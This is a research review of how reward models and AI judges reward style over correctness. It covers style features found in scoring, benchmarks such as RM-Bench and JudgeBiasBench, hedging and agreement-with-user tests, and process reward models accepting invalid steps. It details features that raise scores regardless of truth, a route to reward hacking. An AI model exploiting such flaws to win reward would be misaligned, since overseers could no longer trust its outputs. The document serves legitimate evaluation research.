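Tests with three rewriters and a manual check left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues then tested them on new prompts. They required a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters and corrected for the number of tests. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of them, with the range across rewriters.

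| Added feature | Topic of the prompts | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% |
| Uncited quotation from an official | Invented events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% |
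| Technical terms explained in brackets | The model's consciousness | +1.5 to +2.2 | 26–39% |

The program found the triple spaces partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led to the proposal "minor spelling errors". The reward model penalised these and the next variation, doubled words, but rewarded the one after that, extra spaces. Wang and colleagues later measured the effect of triple spaces in each of the 20 topics. It ranged from +2.4 for conspiracy theories to −3.7 for workplace emails but averaged only 0.07, so a test that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

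The effect of common formatting also depended on the topic. Lists changed the score by an average of 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.3 points for how-to guides. Emojis lowered the score in both cases.

Wang and colleagues rewrote each answer once, to add the feature, and compared it with the unchanged original, because the originals rarely had the feature. Any general improvement by the rewriter would therefore count as an effect of the feature. They told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, and used models from three companies in the hope that their accidental changes would differ. For one candidate feature, long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, the measured effects were +6.4, +0.3 and +1.0 with the three rewriters, and the feature failed the test. Another language model, shown only the pairs, identified the intended change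 correctly or nearly so in 93% of 255 cases. That supports the quality of the rewrites, although a habit shared by all three rewriters could still go unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues also hid artificial preferences in a reward model to test whether the first step of the search could find them. It could find even weak ones, but it did best when only some of the sampled answers had the feature. If none of them has it, the search can only find the feature later, as a variation on another feature.

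Most proposed explanations of a reward model's preferences fail when researchers test them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. To test each explanation, the researchers added the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed only if the first change raised the score and the second lowered it. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model, and the trained explainers' passed 38% to 48% of the time.

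A rewriter that improves every answer would make additions look effective but hide the effect of removals, so requiring both results guards against this problem. For eight of the nine trained explainers, additions did succeed more often than removals.

### When the rewrite changes more than style

Double rewriting cancels out unintended changes that both rewrites make, such as corrected spelling, but not changes that come with the feature itself. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o had to make an answer about a degree in criminal justice more negative, and it changed what the degree is "able" to do into what it is "unable" to do, which reversed the claim. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as the effect of sentiment, though much of it may come from the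 reversed claim.

Length has the same problem whenever a rewriter adds facts to lengthen an answer or cuts facts to shorten it. The problem is greatest for vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to touch briefly on many aspects in one version and to explain one aspect in depth in the other, so the two versions make different claims. In their published example, the vague answer is also divided into labelled topics, while the specific one is in prose. Some of the apparent preference for vagueness could therefore be a preference for structure.

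The instructions can also be wrong. In the appendix of Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper, the instruction listed for removing structure is actually the one for removing flattery. This may be only a copying error. But if GPT-4o received that instruction, the supposedly plain versions may have kept their lists, and the result for structure would be hard to interpret.

Some features don't apply to every text, and forcing them in makes the text strange. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite included the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". A low score for such a sentence may reflect its oddness rather than its negative tone. A reward model's preference for unusual text may also have no effect in training, because the policy may never produce such text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their reward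 model's preference for three spaces between words.

The rewriter also has its own style. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give somewhat higher scores to wording typical of certain language models. In RATE, both versions come from the same rewriter, so this advantage largely cancels out. But RATE then measures a feature's effect in text written by GPT-4o, and the effect may differ in answers from the policy that the reward model will be used to train.

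Finally, the human majority is not a measure of quality. People chose structured versions about as often as the reward models did, so a reward model that favors lists as much as people do has low miscalibration. That preference does harm when the better-formatted answer is wrong, but pairs that keep the substance fixed cannot test this case. Testing it requires pairs with a plain correct answer and an elaborate wrong one.

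## Benchmarks that set style against correctness

Several benchmarks test whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an elaborate wrong one. Each consists of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives that answer the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The best known is RM-Bench (2024), the source of the Schrödinger's cat example.

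### How RM-Bench is built

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for maths and 441 for safety. Each prompt comes with a correct and an incorrect answer. For chat, Liu and colleagues introduced factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several answers, checked them using known solutions and unit tests, and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. For safety, the correct response is to refuse a harmful request, or to answer a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

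GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, right and wrong, so a reward model can't do well just by recognising the stronger author. Only the harmful answers in the safety domain came from another model.

GPT-4o first wrote detailed answers in Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. It then removed the formatting to produce a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that to produce a concise one. This gives three correct and three incorrect answers to each prompt. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons.

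The concise and Markdown versions differ in length much more in chat than in code. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 in the Markdown version, while correct code answers average 503 and 664. A 40-token summary must leave out much of what the original said, so the chat versions differ in completeness as well as style. The detailed wrong answers in chat are also 16% longer on average than the detailed correct ones, so a preference for length can cause errors even when both answers have the same style.

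### Easy, normal and hard accuracy

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reward model adds a fixed style bonus b to its estimate of an answer's quality. The bonus is 0 for a concise answer, 0.5 for a detailed one and 1 for a detailed one with Markdown. If the correct answer has style s and the wrong one has style t, the difference between their scores is

r⁺ − r⁻ = D + b_s − b_t,

where D is the correct answer's lead in estimated quality. The model ranks the pair correctly when this difference is positive. Suppose the leads on ten prompts are 2.2, 1.8, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2, −0.7 and −1.3. Counting the positive differences gives the accuracy for each combination of styles:

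| Style of correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Detailed | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Normal accuracy, the average of the diagonal, is 70%. Both answers there have the same style, so the bonus cancels. Easy accuracy, the average of the three cells below the diagonal, rises to 83.3% because the correct answer is more elaborate and the bonus helps it. Hard accuracy, the average of the three cells above the diagonal, falls to 53.3% because the bonus helps the wrong answer. For example, on the prompt with a lead of 0.3, the model picks the correct answer when both are concise, but picks the wrong one when only the wrong one is detailed.

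Now suppose a correction removes the bonus, or goes too far and turns it into a penalty of the same size.

| Change in score per step of style | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 83.3% | 70% | 53.3% | 68.9% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| −0.5 | 53.3% | 70% | 83.3% | 68.9% |

The penalty gives the best hard accuracy, but the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and relies on style as much as it did at the start. The average doesn't distinguish the bonus from the penalty. Only the three accuracies together show the difference, and a hard accuracy well above the easy accuracy is a sign of overcorrection.

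SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used to score answers in the original study, shows this pattern. Its easy accuracy was 57.5%, its normal accuracy 67.6% and its hard accuracy 69.4%. That hard accuracy was by far the highest among the 20 models with the best averages, but the model ranked only 14th by average.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave each training pair a new weight and retrained a reward model, which reduced its bonus for style without reversing it. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, while the average barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%.

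The three accuracies also allow a rough estimate of the style bonus. If the differences in score follow a normal distribution, an easy accuracy of 87.6% puts their average 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and a hard accuracy of 42.4% puts it 0.19 below. The average style bonus is half the distance between the two, or 0.67 standard deviations. After the reweighting, it was 0.23 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the bonus is the same for every answer, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

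### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average accuracy, 70.1%, but its hard accuracy was only 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. (The 46.6% is for this model alone, although the paper's abstract describes it as the average performance of state-of-the-art models.) The model's hard accuracy was even lower in maths (28.4%) and code (30.7%). Thirteen of the top 20 models had a hard accuracy below 50%.

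Scores rose sharply the next year. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to train reward models on 26 million preference pairs that human annotators and language models helped select. An experimental version, marked 40M below, also used pairs that the selection had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The table compares their models with the best earlier model they tested.

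| Accuracy | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.1% | 91.9% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Normal | 80.0% | 85.7% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Hard | 54.0% | 70.1% | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| Average | 75.4% | 82.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% |

The gap between easy and hard accuracy is 38 points for INF-ORM and 10.5 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. This overstates the decline in style reliance, because accuracies close to 100% have little room to differ. By the estimate used above, the advantage from style fell from 0.66 to 0.39 standard deviations. About three-quarters of the improvement on hard pairs came from a larger lead for correct answers, which also shows in normal accuracy. The base model matters too. The Qwen3 and Llama versions are about the same size and share the same training data, but their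 hard accuracies differ by 16 points.

These figures are on a slightly different scale from those from 2024. The official scoring gives the four domains equal weight, but some later papers seem to weight every prompt equally, which gives chat less weight and maths and safety more. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on correcting finished reward models, reports a hard accuracy of 58.3% for InternLM2-7B. Averaging its results for the four domains equally gives 46.9%, close to the 45.1% reported in 2024. The Skywork paper probably weights every prompt equally too, because its score of 59.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B nearly matches the 60.0% in *BIASREDUCER*, whereas equal weights for the domains would give 54.9%.

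Generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, have also improved. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can either reason first or answer immediately. It scored 88.2% on RM-Bench with reasoning and 80.3% without, but reasoning took about 27 seconds per judgement, compared with about a tenth of a second for an immediate answer. They call 88.2% the best score among comparable models, but they compare against only the Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, not the stronger Llama version. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for a generative judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.2% for one built on a much larger model. None of these scores exceeds those of the best Skywork models of 2025.

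Wu and colleagues also compared existing open models. The generative ones did better on hard pairs and worse on easy pairs than reward models that output only a score. A smaller bonus for style could explain this pattern even if the generative models were no better at detecting errors. However, Wu and colleagues' own model scored almost 8 points higher on average when it reasoned first. Removing a style bonus usually has little effect on the average, so it probably doesn't fully explain that gain.

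### Whether the scores predict how policies perform

Liu and colleagues tested whether a better RM-Bench score leads to a better policy. They compared four policies, each trained by reinforcement learning with the same settings but a different reward model. Each reward model had been trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. When the reward model had a higher hard accuracy in chat, the policy's results on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark for chat models, depended less on length and Markdown.

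They then compared RM-Bench scores with the policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. The abstract calls the RM-Bench correlation strong, but the main text calls it moderate.

The p-values imply 12 data points, one for each combination of policy and type of task. With 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.85, and these points are not independent because they come from only four reward models. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, arguing that code answers tend to share one style. This is reasonable, but being free to choose a measure for each domain makes a high correlation easier to find. The result is weak evidence that RM-Bench predicts policy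 performance, and the experiment is too small to show that RM-Bench predicts it better than RewardBench does.

The reward model that is most accurate on fixed pairs may also not be the best one for training a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with different checkpoints of one generative reward model, and the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the best policy.

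### JudgeBiasBench

RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 features. Seven are properties of the answer: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two are statements of the author's gender or race. The other three, such as which answer comes first, arise only when a judge compares two answers together, so they don't apply to reward models that score each answer separately.

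For each feature, Zhou and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers with human preference labels. For the seven features that are properties of the answer, a language model rewrote both answers, reducing the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. In their example for assertiveness, the correct answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the wrong one is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs. Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs where Gemini's choice still matched the human label, which left about 300 to 400 for each of these seven features.

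Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is

BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before it).

If a reward model judges 80 of 100 pairs correctly and then gets 16 of those 80 wrong, its BSR is 20%. The BSR leaves out pairs the model had already misjudged, which is meant to separate bias from lack of knowledge. The table gives results for three reward models, with an overall figure covering all nine applicable features.

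| Reward model | Accuracy before change | BSR, length | BSR, formatting | BSR, assertiveness | BSR, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 23.3% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 79.8% | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 23.0% |

The first two models are equally accurate on the original pairs, so ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but the second changes from right to wrong twice as often.

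BSR also counts changes unrelated to a preference for the feature. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 288 correct judgements became wrong, but 243 wrong judgements became correct. Its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, and the difference between the two counts was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). Some of the improvements may come from the pairs about gender and race, where the statement was added to the better answer and a model might favour it. In the rewritten pairs, a preference for the added features can't explain an improvement, because they were added to the worse answers. Rewriting may have changed other things about the answers, or the model may have only slightly preferred one answer to begin with.

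The filtering could also have contributed. A pair was more likely to pass the filter if rewriting had made the better answer easier to recognise. The filter also removed every pair in which the added style misled Gemini, and some of those may have been the most deceptive. The benchmark may therefore understate how much style affects reward models.

### Arena-StyleConflict

Arena-StyleConflict uses real votes and real answers, without rewriting the answers. Liu and colleagues, who developed BiasReducer, started with 140,000 votes from Arena and kept single-turn English conversations without code in which the user clearly preferred one answer. From these they selected 1,000 pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much Markdown.

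Five uncorrected reward models did poorly on it:

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 50.7% |

These scores are hard to interpret because, in every pair selected, the answer that counts as correct is the shorter one. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%, and a reward model that switched from favoring elaborate style to penalizing it would also improve. The same paper's correction raised the average score by 18 points, but this benchmark can't show how much of that gain came from more accurate scoring of correctness.

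Selecting on votes causes a second problem, because votes contain mistakes and differences of taste. Suppose the shorter answer is really better in 30% of the pairs that meet the length condition, and voters identify the better answer 80% of the time. The benchmark then keeps the 24% of pairs in which voters correctly chose the shorter answer and the 14% in which they chose it by mistake, so a perfect judge of quality would score 24/38, or 63%. If the shorter answer were better in only 15% of pairs, a perfect judge would score 41%. A score below 50% therefore doesn't by itself prove that a reward model relies on style, although scores near 20% would be hard to explain otherwise.

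The hard pairs of RM-Bench and the rewritten pairs of JudgeBiasBench are one-sided in the same way, since the better answer always has less of the tested feature. RM-Bench offsets this with its easy pairs. Arena-StyleConflict could do the same by adding pairs in which users preferred the longer answer. But even a balanced set of fixed pairs provably cannot certify that a correction will hold once a policy is optimised on the corrected model.

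### Formatting cues in the benchmark itself

A benchmark can also reward reliance on style by accident. RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models and became the standard. Wu and colleagues point out that in its maths pairs, the preferred answer often puts the final result in LaTeX's \boxed{}, while the rejected answer often puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore choose correctly in many pairs by recognising the box, without checking the mathematics. Wu and colleagues note that this favours reward models trained on preference data generated by GPT-4.

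A high RewardBench score is weak evidence that a model can judge correctness. In the Skywork comparison, the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 93.1% on RewardBench but 64.7% on RM-Bench. Across 31 open reward models, Liu and colleagues found that models scoring over 90% on RewardBench didn't consistently do better on seven newer benchmarks than models scoring about 80%. The formatting cue probably explains only part of this, since the benchmarks also differ in tasks and difficulty.

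One way to detect such cues is to change the wording or format of a benchmark's inputs without changing the right choice. *reWordBench* (2025) applies many such changes, which preserve either the meaning of the text or the ranking of the two answers. Leading reward models became much less accurate even after minor changes, sometimes falling significantly below 50% accuracy.

Accuracy below 50% means that the model systematically prefers the worse answer, whereas a drop to 50% could mean only that the unfamiliar wording confused it. Reliance on a formatting cue can push accuracy below 50%. For example, a reward model that always chose the boxed answer would be 90% accurate if the box marked the correct answer in 90% of pairs. Swapping the two formats would reduce its accuracy to 10% without changing the mathematics. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which includes a reproduction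 of reWordBench, likewise attributes the failures to superficial formatting cues and harmless artefacts in the training data.

As a remedy, *reWordBench* proposes training reward models to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. This training also made them more robust to other kinds of changes. When the researchers used these reward models to align language models, the outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with a conventionally trained reward model.

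## Tests of reasoning with known answers

A maths problem has the same correct answer however someone writes the solution. Researchers can therefore vary a solution's style without changing whether its answer is correct, for example by padding it or adding "I'm not entirely sure". If the reward model then scores a wrong answer above a correct one, a difference in taste can't explain the result. Most of these tests check only the final answer, so a "correct" solution may still contain a faulty step.

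### What a held-out test requires

Known answers are also useful for testing corrections, provided the test is held out, meaning that it shares no questions, templates or rewriting model with the data used to build the correction. If the questions overlap, the correction may have learned which answers are right. If the templates overlap, it may have learned only a single phrase. For example, a correction built from answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" might stop the reward model from penalising those words but leave the penalty for "probably" unchanged. If the same language model rewrites the answers in both sets, the correction may have learned that model's habits of wording.

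Fein and colleagues only partly met these conditions when they tested their own correction, which removes directions from a reward model's activations. For hedging, they built the correction on one set of questions and tested it on another, but used the same hedging phrase in both. For length, the same language model wrote all the long answers, following the same instruction. They also tested the correction on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark whose answers they had not rewritten. An uncorrected reward model doesn't need this separation, because it has no correction that could have been fitted to the test data.

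### Length in maths answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. Llama then rewrote the correct solution at greater length, keeping the final answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

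| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older model, DeBERTa, rewards verbosity, while the four newer models seem to penalise it. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without the curation.

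A reward model may reasonably score a padded solution below a concise one, but the penalty should not put a correct solution below an incorrect one. All four newer models made this error more often when solutions were verbose.

### Style preference or failure to check

A reward model can choose a polished wrong answer because it rewards polish or because it can't detect errors in the reasoning. A single pair of answers can't distinguish these causes, but they need different remedies because removing a preference for style doesn't improve a model's ability to detect arithmetic errors.

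Same-style control pairs, like those behind RM-Bench's normal accuracy, separate a failure to check reasoning from a preference for style, because that preference can't help either answer. The table shows four invented reward models. Those that can check reasoning score correct answers one standard deviation higher on average, and those that reward style add one standard deviation to the more elaborate answer's score.

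| Invented reward model | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Correct answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can check, ignores style | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Can check, rewards style | 84% | 50% | 98% |
| Can't check, rewards style | 50% | 16% | 84% |
| Can't check, ignores style | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the wrong answer is more elaborate, the model that can check answers but rewards style scores 50%, the same as the model that can't check answers and ignores style. They differ on the control pairs, where the first scores 84% and the second 50%. Removing the style bonus would raise the first model's accuracy to 84% when the wrong answer is more elaborate, while the second has no such bonus and would stay at 50%.

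DeBERTa's results closely match those of the model that can't check solutions but rewards style. Its accuracy was 83.7% on verbose correct solutions but 49.5% on solutions of similar length, which shows that it couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for length from its activations, its accuracy on the verbose solutions fell to 46.6%.

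The results for the newer models are harder to interpret because the test has no verbose incorrect solutions. The lower accuracy could come from a penalty on length or from difficulty checking a solution of nearly 500 words. The rewriting may also have added mistakes. Fein and colleagues told the language model to keep the answer, but they report no check of the longer text. Pairs in which both solutions are verbose would help distinguish a length penalty from trouble with long reasoning. Accuracy on those pairs should return to about the level for concise solutions if the cause is a length penalty, and stay low if the models have trouble with long reasoning.

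The correction provides indirect evidence for a penalty. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the removal is unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic. However, the direction separates rewritten solutions from originals, so it may reflect the rewriter's other habits as well as length.

The penalty doesn't appear in every setting. Fein and colleagues also had a small language model generate 64 ordinary solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems. The within-prompt correlation between length and reward was 0.30 for DeBERTa but between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, the newer models' scores rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). Longer answers may have been better there, but newer reward models clearly don't favour short answers in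 general. The evidence for overcorrection comes from maths solutions padded to almost three times their original length.

### Hedged answers

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four possible versions as follows:

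r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct).

The hedge may lower a correct answer's score, but not below a wrong answer's. Between two wrong answers, the hedged version should score higher because it is less misleading. The figures below are averages over the four sets.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged correct to direct wrong | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Prefers hedged wrong to direct wrong |
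|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40% | 9.4 | 34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 28% | 30.6 | 5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 53% | 23.1 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 52% | 22.6 | 26% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 27.1 | 5% |

The average loss is 22.6 percentage points. (Fein and colleagues write "22.6%" in their main text, but this is the mean of the five losses in points, not a relative decline.)

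Failure to check the answers can't fully explain these results, because it would only lower accuracy to 50%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B preferred the confident wrong answer 72% of the time. The last column doesn't depend on checking, since both answers make the same wrong claim and differ only in the hedge.

The Skywork models' preference for directness had little to do with whether they could answer the question. On the maths set, they favoured the direct version of the correct answer in 100% of cases when they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and in more than 99% when they hadn't. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 favoured the direct version 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and only 24% when it hadn't, which is closer to the desired behaviour. It preferred the hedged wrong answer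 to the direct one in 63% of cases on the same set, although Fein and colleagues say that all the models preferred direct wrong answers.

The test covers only one hedge, and a rather heavy one. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. If a model is well calibrated, its top-scoring label should indicate higher confidence on questions it answers correctly. The correlation between this label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and almost zero for DeBERTa. Some reward models therefore use stated confidence as information about correctness, but only weakly.

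### Agreement with the user

In the agreement test, the user's message contained a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is 12". Fein and colleagues used only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. If the model then scores a wrong suggested answer above the correct one, adding the suggestion has changed a ranking that was originally correct.

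The five models endorsed the user's wrong suggestion in 24% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 did so in 58%, although it is one of the newer models. The rate also varied by subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B endorsed wrong suggestions on 51% of the maths questions but only 12% of the PlausibleQA questions.

Restricting the questions in this way doesn't guarantee that the reward model could reliably identify the right answers. A model that picks at random among four options gets a quarter of the questions right by luck, and those questions pass the filter. DeBERTa, which performed at chance in the length test, followed the user's suggestion 63% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 60% when it was right. These results show that it tends to agree with the user, but not that the suggestions turned it away from answers it could otherwise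 identify.

Some choices were also unstable. When the user suggested the correct answer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B kept it in only 89% of cases. A control with an irrelevant remark from the user would show how many choices change in response to any change in the prompt.

Agreement with a user can reflect substance as well as style, because the user's suggestion can be right. On maths questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 had got wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 96% of the time. A model that ignored users' suggestions altogether would lose that benefit.

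### What reward models use to check a solution

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models use when they judge a solution. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, they removed or altered parts of the question and the solution. They used four models trained on correctness labels instead of preference pairs. One was an outcome reward model, which scores a whole solution, and three were process reward models, which score each step.

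For one of these models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, removing the question caused the smallest absolute change in score. Pairing the solution with a different question changed the scores more, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them the most of the three, especially on GSM8K. Removing steps from the solution also changed the scores, most of all when only the final answer was left.

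Xu and colleagues then used the altered inputs to choose among several solutions. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions over four maths benchmarks. The Skywork model chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the Llama models chose among 8 from a much weaker policy.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork, step-level, 1.5B | Llama, outcome, 8B | Llama, step-level, 8B |
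|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single solution, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the steps | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and don't check whether it answers the question. Removing the question caused only a small loss, but this is less striking when compared with the gain from selection. With the Skywork model, selection added only 2.1 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points, or about a fifth. The Llama models lost 23% and 29% of their gains.

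A solution also tends to repeat the numbers and conditions of its question, so a reader who saw only the solution could still find many of the errors. The large effect of changing the numbers counts in the models' favour, because a solution to the original problem is usually wrong for the altered one. The plots don't show whether the scores rose or fell, but if a model had ignored the question, its scores would not have changed. But the experiments show that these models can rank solutions fairly well without the question, so good ranking doesn't prove that a model has checked the solution against the question.

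### Polished but invalid steps

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of style and reasoning separately on two process reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. To test style, they used GPT-4o to rephrase solutions or change how wordy they were, without changing the argument. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score changed by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions, so by this measure style had little effect on either model's scores.

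Damage to the reasoning had less consistent effects. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's usually stayed high, possibly because the Qwen model learned to locate the first wrong step and a correct solution to another problem has none. When GPT-4o inserted false assumptions into the solutions, the Qwen model's score fell by almost the full scale in some cases and hardly at all in many others. The Skywork model's penalties were weaker overall.

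Tiwari and colleagues suggest that such models detect fluent reasoning instead of verifying logic. Their results are better evidence that the models fail to verify logic than that they detect fluency. The models often missed invalid reasoning, but the tests with rephrased text showed no sign that they gave higher scores for better wording. They resemble the invented model that ignores style and can't check reasoning, although they could partly check it.

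Step-level models also miss many errors in other tests. *PRMBench* (2025) contains 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labelled steps, and the process reward models tested on it were only partly able to detect errors. *R-PRM* (2025) uses the term "deception resistance" for the ability to reject information that looks correct but contains a subtle error.

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared how often models accepted correct and incorrect steps. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but rejected only 31% of the incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are, because a failed solution usually contains many correct steps. A model trained on such data can do well by accepting most steps.

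Accepting wrong solutions does lasting harm in best-of-N. Suppose a reward model only accepts or rejects, and the system picks at random among the accepted solutions. If a share p of the solutions is correct, and the model accepts all of these and a share α of the wrong ones, then accuracy for large N approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) · α).

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the limit is 77% no matter how many solutions the policy generates. If the model rejected 30% of the correct solutions and all of the wrong ones, the limit would be 100%.

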